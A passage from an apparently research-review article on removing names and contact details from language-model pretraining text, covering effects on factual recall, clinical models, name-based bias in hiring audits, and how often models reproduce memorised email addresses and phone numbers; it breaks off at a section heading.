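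Masking almost certainly reduces recall, because a model can't learn Dante's birthplace from pages that name neither Dante nor Florence. When the researchers trained simple classifiers to identify people, places and other entities from the models' internal activations, accuracy was 78.4% for the standard model and 52.1% for the one trained on placeholders. It is less certain that masking eliminates nearly all recall, as it appeared to in the main results. Researchers could settle this by fine-tuning both models on some questions with real names and testing them on others.

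Masking only people's names would also remove less knowledge. A model trained on that text could still learn the capital of France, what a company makes and when a war ended, all of which the Knowledgeless corpus hides.

### Answering from text

The same models did better than the standard ones when the benchmark supplied the text they needed. These results are for the 1.7-billion-parameter pair trained on 20 billion tokens.

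| Test | Names kept | Names masked |
|---|---:|---:|
| LAMA, with text | 38.9 | 45.6 |
| SQuAD, with text | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| Natural Questions (real web searches), with text | 25.9 | 30.6 |
| FEVER (checking claims against evidence) | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| HaluBench (spotting unsupported answers) | 70.4 | 80.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 43.1 | 48.3 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step yes-or-no questions) | 66.7 | 71.6 |
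| PIQA (everyday physics) | 75.0 | 80.7 |

Cohen and colleagues conclude that a model with no facts to fall back on learns to read its sources more carefully. This is plausible, but placeholders also make some of these tests easier. The standard model has to spell out an answer like "Leonardo DiCaprio" piece by piece, while the model trained with placeholders only has to pick the right one from the few in the passage, and a program then restores the name exactly. Cohen and colleagues did not fine-tune and test a standard model on masked text, so they cannot separate the effect of better reading from that of an easier format.

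Tags do not automatically help a model that has not trained on them. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) gave five ordinary models masked versions of 11 benchmarks and restored the names in their answers before scoring. On RGB, where the model answers from retrieved documents, scores fell by between 22 and 47 percentage points. Scores typically changed by less than five points on tests of school science, commonsense and instruction following. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, all five did as well or better with names masked. Telling a model that its prompt had been anonymised made no discernible difference. Masking the test alone can therefore raise or lower scores by more than most of the differences in the Knowledgeless study.

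The commonsense results are harder to attribute to input format, because a question such as "How do you show that you are agreeing with someone?" contains no name and is the same input for both models. When an ablation gave the masked-text model real names instead of masked input, its average on the three commonsense tests fell only slightly, from 70.7 to 70.3, and its FEVER score fell from 93.8 to 89.6. This suggests that the model can handle real names. However, the ablation's scores cannot be compared with those of the standard models, because it gives 69.2 for CommonsenseQA with masked input, while no model in the main results exceeds 48.3, and the paper does not explain the difference.

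The advantage also appeared when the models worked from search results. The researchers retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each question by keyword search and gave them to the pair trained on 10 billion tokens. Masking names in pretraining raised scores from 35.7 to 44.9 on Natural Questions and from 52.8 to 63.4 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The paper emphasises these relative gains of 20–25%. On FEVER, the score rose from 79.6 to 84.2, a relative gain of 6%.

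Models trained on masked text were also more likely to decline to answer when they lacked evidence. On Natural Questions, they declined 19% of the time, compared with 11% for the standard model. When they could choose whether to search, they searched for 56% of questions instead of 41%, and the share of answers without support fell from 21.5% to 13.2%. This behaviour would be useful in an assistant that always has a search engine, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may do worse than a standard one when retrieval fails.

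They also measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the mismatch:

error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |accuracy − average confidence|

At 20 billion tokens, masking reduced the model's calibration error from 0.104 to 0.076. A model that is 90% confident but right only 80% of the time has an error of 0.10. Confidence here is the probability of the first token of an answer. For a placeholder, that token is the whole name, but for the standard model it may be only the first syllable, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing.

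Pretraining loss was higher for the model trained on masked text. With 10 billion tokens, its final loss on held-out text was 2.26, against 0.95 for the standard model. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 10% and 39% for each correct token. The masked-text model had harder text to predict, so the gap does not mean that its English was worse. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on masked text averaged 65.8 and its standard counterpart 64.4. Arbitrary identifiers do not fully explain the gap in loss. Guessing one of 100 at random gives a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6, so new names would have to make up more than a quarter of all tokens to raise the average by 1.3. The standard model's loss is also surprisingly low for its size and amount of training, which makes the comparison harder to trust.

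The researchers also tried replacing random tokens in the training text with a placeholder, hiding random stretches of text, and swapping each name for another of the same type, but none of these had the same effect.

| Training text | Natural Questions, with retrieval | Calibration error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | 35.7 | 0.115 |
| Random tokens masked | 36.9 | 0.109 |
| Random stretches hidden | 37.5 | 0.107 |
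| Names swapped | 38.1 | 0.104 |
| Names masked | 44.9 | 0.083 |

In a separate comparison, random masking reduced closed-book recall only from 34.1 to 28.7. These controls rule out the possibility that any noise in the training text would have the same effect. But the last model in the table may still have had an easier test, because it was the only one that worked with placeholder names at test time.

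### Removing only contact details

General-knowledge tests do not cover the contact details that developers of open corpora mask. *Dolma* reports no difference in its test runs between deleting and tagging these details, and gives no separate result for leaving them in. However, its developers tagged strings in only 0.02% of web documents, and so small a change could hardly affect what a model learns about history or geography.

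*KLUE* (2021), which introduced a set of Korean language tests and models, describes a trade-off between removing personal information and a pretrained model's performance. Its developers therefore removed only 16 types of personal information that regexes can detect. Any loss in performance presumably depends on how many harmless strings, such as part numbers and programming constants, a pipeline damages. Tests of general knowledge would be unlikely to show this loss.

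### Models trained on de-identified medical notes

Hospitals have a stronger reason to remove names. For *Downstream Task Performance of BERT Models Pre-Trained Using Automatically De-Identified Clinical Data* (2022), Vakili, Lamproudis and colleagues used over 2 million Swedish patient records to continue pretraining a Swedish BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words and is mainly used to label or classify text. They trained it on two versions of the notes altered to remove names, and compared the results with a model trained on the originals.

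A detector marked 83.9 million items in the notes, including names, dates, places and clinics. One version of the notes replaced these items with realistic invented ones. The other dropped every sentence that contained a marked item, which removed 14% of the sentences and 19% of the text. The table gives F1 scores on six tasks after fine-tuning on unaltered records.

| Task | No medical pretraining | Original notes | Pseudonyms | Sentences dropped |
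|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Assigning diagnosis codes | 0.799 | 0.833 | 0.832 | 0.833 |
| Finding personal information | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.929 |
| Finding symptoms, drugs and so on | 0.803 | 0.858 | 0.861 | 0.854 |
| Classifying how certain a diagnosis is | 0.635 | 0.732 | 0.736 | 0.731 |
| Finding diagnoses and their certainty | 0.630 | 0.682 | 0.684 | 0.672 |
| Recognising drug side effects | 0.183 | 0.199 | 0.191 | 0.199 |

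Pseudonymised notes were about as useful as the originals. Dropping sentences made the model noticeably worse only at finding personal information, which is unsurprising because it had seen fewer examples of it.

The detector found 97% of first names and surnames on labelled test notes, but only 55% of full dates, 40% of phone numbers and 35% of ages. Many real dates, phone numbers and ages therefore stayed in the "de-identified" text. The result shows that replacing almost all names did little harm, but it is weaker evidence about replacing the other types of information.

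A follow-up paper, *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* (Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis, 2024), extended the method to the fine-tuning data, using 300 models trained across five tasks. Of 150 statistical comparisons, 126 showed no significant difference. The model pretrained on original notes did not beat the one pretrained on pseudonymised notes in any of the other 24. With unaltered fine-tuning data, the model pretrained on pseudonymised notes scored slightly higher on four of the five tasks. The researchers do not conclude that pseudonyms improve pretraining in general, because all 300 models came from only two pretraining runs.

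These findings do not contradict the Knowledgeless results. The Swedish tests measure whether a model can recognise a drug or diagnosis in a note it is given, which does not require knowledge about particular people. Both clinical models also started from the weights of a general Swedish model already trained on ordinary text full of names. The results are reassuring for hospitals, but they provide no evidence about whether a chatbot could still name a novel's author if names were removed before pretraining.

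### What placeholders and pseudonyms do to output

Pretrained models, like fine-tuned ones, can output placeholders. The clearest example involves MIMIC-III, a collection of American intensive-care notes in which bracketed tags replace personal details. In *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025) counted 11.2 million tags, about 6% of the corpus. They continued pretraining several BERT-like models on these notes and on a copy that replaced the tags with invented details.

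When the models were asked to fill in a hidden doctor's name after "Dr.", the model trained on tags produced an asterisk, one of the characters used in the tags, and the model trained on pseudonyms produced "Jones". For an admission date, the first produced "[ - 8 - 00" and the second "2011 - 9 - 9". These examples show that tags can appear in a model's output, but not how often, and they all come from places where a tag had been. Dolma has a far lower density of tags, so ordinary answers from a model trained on it would be much less likely to contain one.

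Realistic output did not reliably make the models better at their task of finding personal information in other medical records. Landes and colleagues report these F1 scores, averaged over types of information.

| Model | Trained on tags | Trained on pseudonyms |
|---|---:|---:|
| RoBERTa base | 97.7 | 97.5 |
| RoBERTa large | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| XLM-RoBERTa base | 96.9 | 97.2 |
| XLM-RoBERTa large | 97.7 | 98.0 |

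Pseudonyms helped the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa and slightly hurt the English-only RoBERTa large. The difference for RoBERTa base was not statistically significant. Some of the harm came from poor replacements. After training on invented hospital names, RoBERTa large more often mistook medical companies and abbreviations for hospitals. However, it correctly treated "Gleason" as a cancer score named after a doctor, which the version trained on tags got wrong.

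Evidence from other stages mostly favours pseudonyms. The 2024 Swedish study cites two comparisons of replacement methods in data for training or fine-tuning, one on Swedish medical text and one on eight general tasks. Pseudonyms did the least damage in both. *Say Something Else* (2026) tested seven frontier models without retraining them and found that pseudonyms preserved 98.5% of the usefulness of an unprotected baseline, while suppressing the details preserved 86.6%. Deußer and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini performed better with a different tag for each name than with one fixed marker for all of them. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from being able to tell people apart, which numbered placeholders also allow.

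However, none of these tests covers the risk that a model answering from memory will repeat false facts it learned from pseudonyms. If the false name changes from page to page, no single error is reinforced much. The closest experiment is the Knowledgeless control that swapped names, but Cohen and colleagues do not report its closed-book score, so it is unknown how many of the swapped facts it learned.

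### Whom a scrubbed model would still know

The relationship between document count and recall can be used to estimate which people a model would no longer know about. Suppose a developer masks only people's names. A document linking Dante to Florence then keeps "Florence", and the link remains if the masking misses "Dante". The table applies the BLOOM slope to people with different numbers of documents linking them to a fact.

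| Documents linking name and fact | Nothing masked | 13% of mentions survive | 1% survive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 55% | 46% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 36% | 25% |
| 100 | 35% | 26% | Below 25% |

On these assumptions, a detector that misses 13% of names would leave a large model with much of its knowledge of famous people. The amount of text also matters. The standard 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to complete a third of the LAMA statements from a corpus of 20 billion tokens. FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens, so 13% of its names would be about 100 times as many as that whole corpus contains. Cohen and colleagues leave open whether recall would still collapse in training runs of trillions of tokens.

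But detectors miss some names more often than others. A detector that recognises "Barack Obama" will find the name on nearly every page where it appears, so 1% or fewer of his mentions might remain. Cohen and colleagues think the names left in their corpus are mostly rare. Audits of name detectors suggest that many would also be short names, names that double as ordinary words, and names from communities whose names are detected poorly. Masking without exceptions could therefore remove a larger share of the mentions of Dante than of somebody with an unusual name who appears on 50 web pages.

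A model can also learn facts about a person whose name has been removed. If book titles stay in the text, it can learn that the author of the *Divine Comedy* was born in Florence without learning his name. It would then fail a question that names Dante but could answer the same question about the poem's author. The same applies to anyone the text identifies by a unique description, such as the only blind piano tuner in Tarnbeck.

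Leaving public figures' names in place, as OpenAI intends Privacy Filter to do, avoids most of the loss. In Uppala's test on English encyclopaedic text, where most people are public figures, the filter marked 28% of the names. As a rough estimate, someone with 10,000 relevant documents would therefore keep 7,200, and by the same slope expected recall would fall by only 1.4 points. Some public figures would lose much more than this if the filter masked their names on nearly every page and never masked others'.

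The other extreme is private people whom fewer than 10 web pages link to a given fact. Even a very large model correctly answered only about a quarter of trivia questions with so few supporting pages. Masking these people's names therefore removes little general knowledge, though it may still matter for their privacy.

Most of the lost knowledge would probably concern people between these extremes, such as local councillors, working scientists and minor novelists. If 100 documents link a councillor to a planning decision and the filter treats her as private in 90 of them, expected recall falls from 35% to 25%. Scores on standard benchmarks would barely change, since most TriviaQA questions concern facts that appear in 100 to 100,000 documents, and many concern people whom a filter would recognise as public. A better test would group questions by how often the training text mentions the person.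 *LMEnt* (2025) provides some of what this requires: a pretraining corpus with every mention of an entity labelled, models trained on it, and a tool for finding the passages that mention a given person. Researchers could mask chosen people in that corpus, retrain the models and ask about those people by name.

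## Whether removing names makes models fairer

Models learn about groups as well as individuals from names. If pages about nurses mention Lisa and Barbara more often than Robert and Charles, a model trained on them becomes more likely to predict "nurse" after a woman's name. Replacing all four names with placeholders would remove that association, so masking names before pretraining might make a model treat people more equally.

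*Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) reports gendered associations between first names and jobs in the base version of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, whose developers masked email addresses but not names. A base model has not had the training that turns it into an assistant, so the associations must come from pretraining. The researchers gave it the opening "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a" with different first names. Female names often led to "nurse" or "teacher", and male names to professional, athletic and executive jobs. The split for "doctor" was 59% to 41% in favour of male names, though "lawyer" had no clear male lean.

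### How finished models respond to names

Masking names can only make models fairer if finished models treat people differently because of their names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models with a method that economists use to detect discrimination by employers. For each of 6,006 real US job postings, the researchers invented four pairs of applicants. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model judged one applicant at a time and decided whether to offer a phone interview.

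GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points

The table gives results for some of the models. Positive figures favour White names or men, and negative ones favour Black names or women.

| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
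| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

No model released since 2024 significantly favoured White names. The largest gaps in the other direction were 3.01 points for race, in Llama 3.1 8B, and 5.80 for gender, in Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training changed the direction of the gaps, but they did not test this, and only one of their models dates from before 2024. If they are right, the effect of masking names in pretraining is hard to predict, because later training that offsets a bias towards White names could create the opposite bias if masking had already removed the first.

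The newest models in these audits show smaller differences. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 of a place on average, which was about as large as any demographic effect, or larger. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which covers the same three areas, reports significant differences in 4 of 34 comparisons. In all four, people with names typical of White men scored lowest.

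Names have clearer effects on small models and in some other tasks. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026), small open models chose between two first names to complete a sentence, 300,000 times in all. The models favoured women's names and mostly favoured older and more popular ones, while race had a weak effect that differed in direction between models. But they also favoured whichever name came first, by odds of between 2.5 to 1 and 22 to 1. In *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), four models wrote nearly a million résumé summaries. Changing the name left the facts largely the same, but the most extreme evaluative wording varied, especially in open models.

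Names still affect some current models' hiring decisions, but the effects are mostly small and no longer consistently favour White men. This limits how much fairer a developer could make a model by removing names.

### What remains without names

The main argument against masking names is that other words reveal the same information, such as a person's gender. A biography with its subject's name removed may still contain "she", "her husband" or the name of a women's college.

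The classic test is *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). The researchers collected 397,340 online biographies and trained three kinds of classifier to predict which of 28 occupations each person had. For each occupation, they calculated

gender gap = share of women classified correctly − share of men classified correctly

The simplest classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it recognised, so a recruiter using it would see a smaller share of women than the data contains.

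De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" and retrained the classifiers. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the gaps shrank but remained large for some occupations. The classifiers still tended to do better on whichever gender dominated an occupation, though the correlation between the gender gap and women's share of the occupation fell from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74. Separate classifiers predicted a person's gender from the scrubbed text with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" were the most predictive, and the neural occupation classifier gave "women" more weight after scrubbing than before.

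Because the researchers removed names and pronouns together, their results do not show what removing names alone would do. Their neural classifier also started from word embeddings, numerical representations of words, learned from unscrubbed web text. When tested on biographies containing "she", the classifier trained without that word gave it more weight than the one trained with it. Scrubbing the later training data had not removed what the embeddings already encoded. The replication in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) has a similar limitation, since it scrubbed biographies used to fine-tune RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which had already been trained on unscrubbed text.

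Names by themselves affect how models identify occupations. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) gave language models the same biographies with different first names. The models identified occupations more accurately when the name matched the occupation's gender stereotype, and tended to misclassify pastors with very feminine names and dietitians with masculine ones. Averages can hide such errors because opposite gaps cancel out. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), Llama 3.1's overall gender gap on the original biographies is 6 points, but the root-mean-square gap across occupations, which prevents this cancelling, is 28.5.

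Recent résumé studies remove names from the prompt rather than the training text, but they show how much other details reveal about a candidate. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on invented Singaporean résumés without names. The models inferred ethnicity with an F1 of at least 0.925 and gender with an F1 of at least 0.911. The languages a candidate listed were enough on their own to reveal ethnicity. When making hiring choices, the models favoured résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

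*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested résumés that all listed English as the only language. Models could still use activities, interests and community work to identify the background each résumé was meant to suggest. They did so 75.7% of the time on average, and every time when the clues were explicit. But scores for candidates from minority backgrounds differed from those for Anglo candidates by less than 0.13 points out of 100. A model can therefore infer someone's background without noticeably changing its decision. The test format also matters. Minority candidates appeared to be at a severe disadvantage when the models had to pick one of two résumés, but this disadvantage disappeared once ties were allowed.

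The clues left after names are removed also differ by group and language. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that gender was easy to recover from anonymised, gender-neutral German résumés written by language models, but ethnicity was not.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the gender gap in language models' salary estimates comes from names and pronouns. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, with the same qualifications in both, and five older models estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. The versions differed in the heading, which gave a name, title and pronouns, and in descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The researchers varied the heading and the descriptions separately on 300 résumés. Where the heading had a measurable effect, it accounted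 for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, so removing it would have left between two-fifths and two-thirds. The remaining gap may be smaller for real résumés, because the researchers deliberately chose stereotyped descriptions.

### Changing the pretraining text

Swapping pronouns during pretraining can reduce gender bias as well. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) repeated a stretch of OLMo 2's training from early checkpoints with one change. In documents that mentioned a stereotyped profession, it swapped the pronouns to the other gender and left names alone. It then tested whether the models could tell which of two people a pronoun in a sentence referred to. At both 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the models still did better on stereotypical sentences, but by a smaller margin than before.

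Cohen and colleagues masked names in the Knowledgeless training text but kept pronouns because they considered them a basic part of language. They acknowledge that the models may learn gender bias from pronouns. For example, the sentence "PERSON1 finished her shift on the ward" still links women with nursing.

Another option is to replace names and other references to a group with those of a different group. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) trained a program to do this and used it to rewrite the training text of RoBERTa, a BERT-like model. In each passage of up to 256 tokens, the program changed the gender, race or age of one reference, along with the names, nouns and pronouns that depended on it. They called the model trained on the rewritten text FairBERTa. The table gives the percentage of tests that revealed bias. For CrowS-Pairs, it instead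 gives the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model favours the more stereotypical sentence, which would ideally be 50.

| Test | 16 GB, original | 16 GB, rewritten | 160 GB, original | 160 GB, rewritten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HolisticBias, gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| HolisticBias, race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
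| Word and sentence associations | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |

Rewriting reduced gender bias on every test and left accuracy on language-understanding tasks almost unchanged. The results for race were weaker, and on CrowS-Pairs the model trained on 160 gigabytes of rewritten text did worse than the one trained on the original text. The 16-gigabyte comparison is more reliable because the researchers trained both models themselves, whereas for 160 gigabytes they compared FairBERTa with the RoBERTa model that other researchers had released.

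Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, found a similar pattern in a small model trained on about 100 million words. They also added a copy of each gendered sentence with the gender reversed, which lowered bias. Duplicating the same number of random sentences lowered it only slightly, so the balance between genders mattered more than the repetition. Their tests, like most of those for FairBERTa, measure the probabilities a model assigns to words or sentences, not whether an assistant would treat two job applicants equally.

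Both experiments changed names together with pronouns and other words, and balanced the associations rather than deleting the names. No published study appears to have pretrained matched models with and without personal names and compared how they treat social groups. The Knowledgeless pairs come closest, but their procedure also masks names in prompts. Every applicant's name would become PERSON1, so a name-swap audit would show almost no gap even if the model had strong associations with real names.

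A better experiment would train models on four versions of the same text: one unchanged, one with people's names masked, one with gendered pronouns neutralised, and one with both changes. A fifth version, with random words masked, would show whether masking any words has the same effect. Researchers would then give all five models the same assistant training and test them with real names before and after that training. With 24,024 pairs of applicants, the margin of error for GPT-3.5 Turbo's race gap was about 0.3 points, so an audit of that size could probably detect a 2-point gap shrinking by half. Repeating each training run would show how much the gap varies by chance.

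Detectors complicate the experiment because they miss names from some groups more often than names from others. The model could still learn associations with the missed names, while the removed names would be nearly new to it. Another run that masked the same share of every group's names would show how much this matters. Keeping the names of public figures could also skew which names remain. Qian and colleagues cite an estimate that 70% of gendered sentences in Wikipedia refer to men.

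### Treatment, knowledge and protection

A model can treat the names in a prompt equally and still know more about some groups than others, or protect some groups' private details better. A model that had never seen a name might rate Black and White applicants the same, but it also couldn't name novelists from either group.

Changes that make a model treat people more fairly can also damage its knowledge. *DiFair* (2023) reports that methods for reducing gender bias in language models often made them worse at using gender when it was relevant. In one of FairBERTa's example rewrites, Queen Victoria becomes King Victor, which weakens the link between gender and royalty but teaches the model something false about British history.

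Uneven scrubbing can also affect people's privacy more than it affects what a model knows about them. Suppose 1,000 documents link a novelist to her home town. At the miss rates of Google's detector for rarer names, 512 of them would still name her after scrubbing if her name is Asian or Pacific Islander, and 186 if it is White. Based on the slope measured on BLOOM, expected recall of the fact would be 42% in the first case and 38% in the second. But any home address that the detector also missed could appear beside her name in nearly three times as many documents in the first case. A name-swap audit of job applications would not reveal either difference.

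## How much personal data models reproduce

How much leakage scrubbing can prevent depends on how often models trained on unscrubbed text reproduce personal details. Researchers need to search the training text to measure this reliably, because otherwise they cannot tell a reproduced address from an invented one. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

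### Exact completions in Pythia

In their regex audit of the Pile, Subramani and colleagues confirmed by hand that 483 strings were real email addresses, phone numbers or IP addresses. They then tested whether six Pythia models, all trained on the Pile, would reproduce these strings. Each model received up to 80 tokens of the text before a string and continued with its most probable token at every step. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 66 of the strings exactly, or 13.6%. The smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 13. Both counts of reproduced strings are calculated from the published percentages.

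| Type | Strings tested | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Email addresses | 214 | 5 (2.3%) | 27 (12.6%) | 42 (19.6%) |
| IP addresses | 127 | 6 (4.7%) | 10 (7.9%) | 18 (14.2%) |
| Phone numbers | 61 | 1 (1.6%) | 2 (3.3%) | 2 (3.3%) |
| Phone numbers with +1 | 81 | 1 (1.2%) | 1 (1.2%) | 4 (4.9%) |

Phone numbers are harder to reproduce than email addresses because less of the number can be predicted from the surrounding text. For numbers without a country code, the largest model got the area code right 20% of the time, but the other seven digits only 3% of the time. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference in two small models that generate text by filling in hidden tokens, which reproduced very few email addresses and no phone numbers.

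The 19.6% for emails is not an estimate for all 12.6 million addresses in the Pile. Subramani and colleagues sampled separately from five kinds of text, and they sampled appearances rather than distinct addresses. Within one kind of text, an address that appears 1,000 times was therefore 1,000 times as likely to be tested as one that appears once, and models memorise repeated strings more easily. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 15% to 25%.

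The researchers also scored partial matches. They divided the number of single-character edits needed to turn the model's output into the real string by the length of the real string, then subtracted the result from one. With only 10 tokens of preceding text, the largest model averaged 0.34. This is weak evidence of memorization, because any two 20-character Gmail addresses score at least 0.5. A bigger problem is that the researchers did not run the same test on text the models had never seen, so it is unclear how many of the 66 exact matches were guesses.

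### How much of the answer is in the prompt

Luo and colleagues measured how often multilingual models trained on mC4, a web corpus, reproduce email addresses and phone numbers. They tested nearly 49,000 email addresses and a similar number of phone numbers in 32 languages. When given the 100 tokens before each string, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

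They then measured how much of each answer the prompt already contained. After converting both texts to lower case and removing spaces and punctuation, they calculated

overlap = length of the longest run of characters found in both prompt and answer / length of the answer

For an email address, they calculated this separately for the part before the @ sign and for the domain without its ending (such as ".com"), then averaged the two, weighted by length. The table shows the measure for invented addresses for Ilona Marwick, the treasurer in the Tarnbeck notice.

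| Prompt | Address | Before the @ | Domain | Overlap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Her name and the word "email" | Her first name and surname at Gmail | 12 of 12 | 4 of 5 | 0.94 |
| Her name and the word "email" | ilona.marwick@tarnbeckchess.example | 12 of 12 | 2 of 13 | 0.56 |
| The notice up to "write to" | ilona.marwick@tarnbeckchess.example | 12 of 12 | 13 of 13 | 1.00 |
| The notice up to "write to" | imw1974@tarnbeckchess.example | 1 of 7 | 13 of 13 | 0.70 |

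In the first row, the word "email" contains four of the five letters of "gmail". In the third row, a model that had never seen the notice could build the address from the names of the club and the treasurer.

The email addresses that the 13-billion-parameter model reproduced had an average overlap of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. The model reproduced almost none of the email addresses with an overlap below 0.5. Half of the 118 phone numbers it reproduced were French, which Luo and colleagues attribute to large groups of nearly identical numbers. They write that the model reproduced phone numbers only when the overlap was high, but their detailed results include an English number with an overlap of 0.20 and a Swedish one with 0.33, so the model does appear to have memorized a few strings.

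Prompts that gave only a person's name, or the name and one other contact detail, produced 172 correct email addresses, a success rate of 0.06%. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, and the part before the @ sign nearly always matched the person's name.

The best evidence that the model guesses email addresses rather than recalling them comes from 16,826 examples whose addresses were not in the training data. At every level of overlap, the model produced these addresses about as often as those it had trained on. This comparison does not depend on the threshold chosen for high overlap. However, success rates were around 1%, so the comparison could miss a small number of memorised addresses.

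### Memory or guesswork

The two studies' email results differ by a factor of 18, probably in part because the addresses came from different kinds of text. Luo and colleagues took theirs from passages that contained an email address, an international phone number and one identifiable name, which would often be contact pages. The Pile also includes research papers and archived emails, in which one address can recur many times. The models, their training data and the test settings differed too. For example, Luo and colleagues stopped each answer after 15 tokens, which would cut off a long address. Language does not explain the gap, because the model they tested reproduced 21 of 2,000 English addresses, close to its overall rate.

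They also tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, on addresses from the Enron emails, a public archive of messages from a US energy company. They report 333 exact completions, or 0.95%, which implies about 35,000 prompts. But their name-only test on the same archive implies only about 3,333 people, the size of a standard Enron test set. If both tests used one prompt per person, the completion rate would be 10%, much closer to Pythia's. The paper does not resolve this discrepancy, so the 0.95% is not a reliable sign that models trained on the Pile rarely reproduce addresses.

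Excluding answers with a high overlap can also discard memorised addresses. In the last row of the table, the prompt reveals the club's domain but almost nothing about "imw1974". A model that completed this address would almost certainly have memorised it, but a cut-off of 0.5 would exclude it because the overlap is 0.70. Even when the prompt makes an address fully predictable, the model may have memorised it, and the overlap cannot show whether the model guessed.

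Other experiments found recall that is hard to explain as guesswork. *PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-J on 308 people from the Enron emails, each with an email domain that nobody else in the group used. Given only a name and 256 attempts per person, the model produced the right address for 43 of them (14%). Those addresses were at 43 different domains, so guessing common ones such as Gmail or Hotmail could explain only a few. The model might have inferred some domains from where people worked, but it would then have been using something it remembered about them.

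*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) compares how often a model completes contact details from text it has and has not seen. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Enron emails completed 1.95% of the addresses in messages it had trained on and 0.12% of those in messages it had not. For phone numbers, the rates were 1.75% and 0.05%. These results show that models can memorise contact details, but the rates do not apply to pretraining, because fine-tuning on a small collection makes memorisation much more likely.

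Models can also produce real email addresses when the prompt doesn't name anyone. According to *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), 5,000 such prompts to GPT-J yielded an average of 374 distinct addresses that appear in the Enron emails. Some may be chance combinations of common names with Enron's domain. When Luo and colleagues asked their largest model in 32 languages for lists of email addresses, only 140 of those it produced were in the training text, and the output often included generic addresses, such as those beginning with "info@".

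The evidence suggests that models memorise some personal strings, especially repeated ones, and guess many others. Even a low rate of reproduction can affect many people. If a model could reproduce 1% of the estimated 12.6 million email addresses in the Pile, that would be 126,000 appearances, though they would involve far fewer distinct people.

### Why masking addresses may not stop guesses

Most open pipelines mask email addresses but not names, so a model may still be able to guess Ilona's address from her name and the club's domain. It could learn how addresses are usually formed from those that a regex misses, or from pages that explain the pattern. The studies of such guessing all used models trained on unscrubbed text, so it is uncertain how well a model would guess after seeing few real addresses.

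A correctly guessed address can harm Ilona as much as a memorised one, because a harasser needs only an address that works. But a stranger could make the same guess without a model. The model reveals more if her address is "imw1974", which a stranger could not work out. Masking is most useful for strings like this, and for phone numbers, because the model can reliably produce them only by memorising them. A test of scrubbing should therefore report hard-to-guess strings separately. If it counts all correct answers together, the correct guesses that remain after scrubbing could hide a large fall in memorisation.

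### Asking more than once

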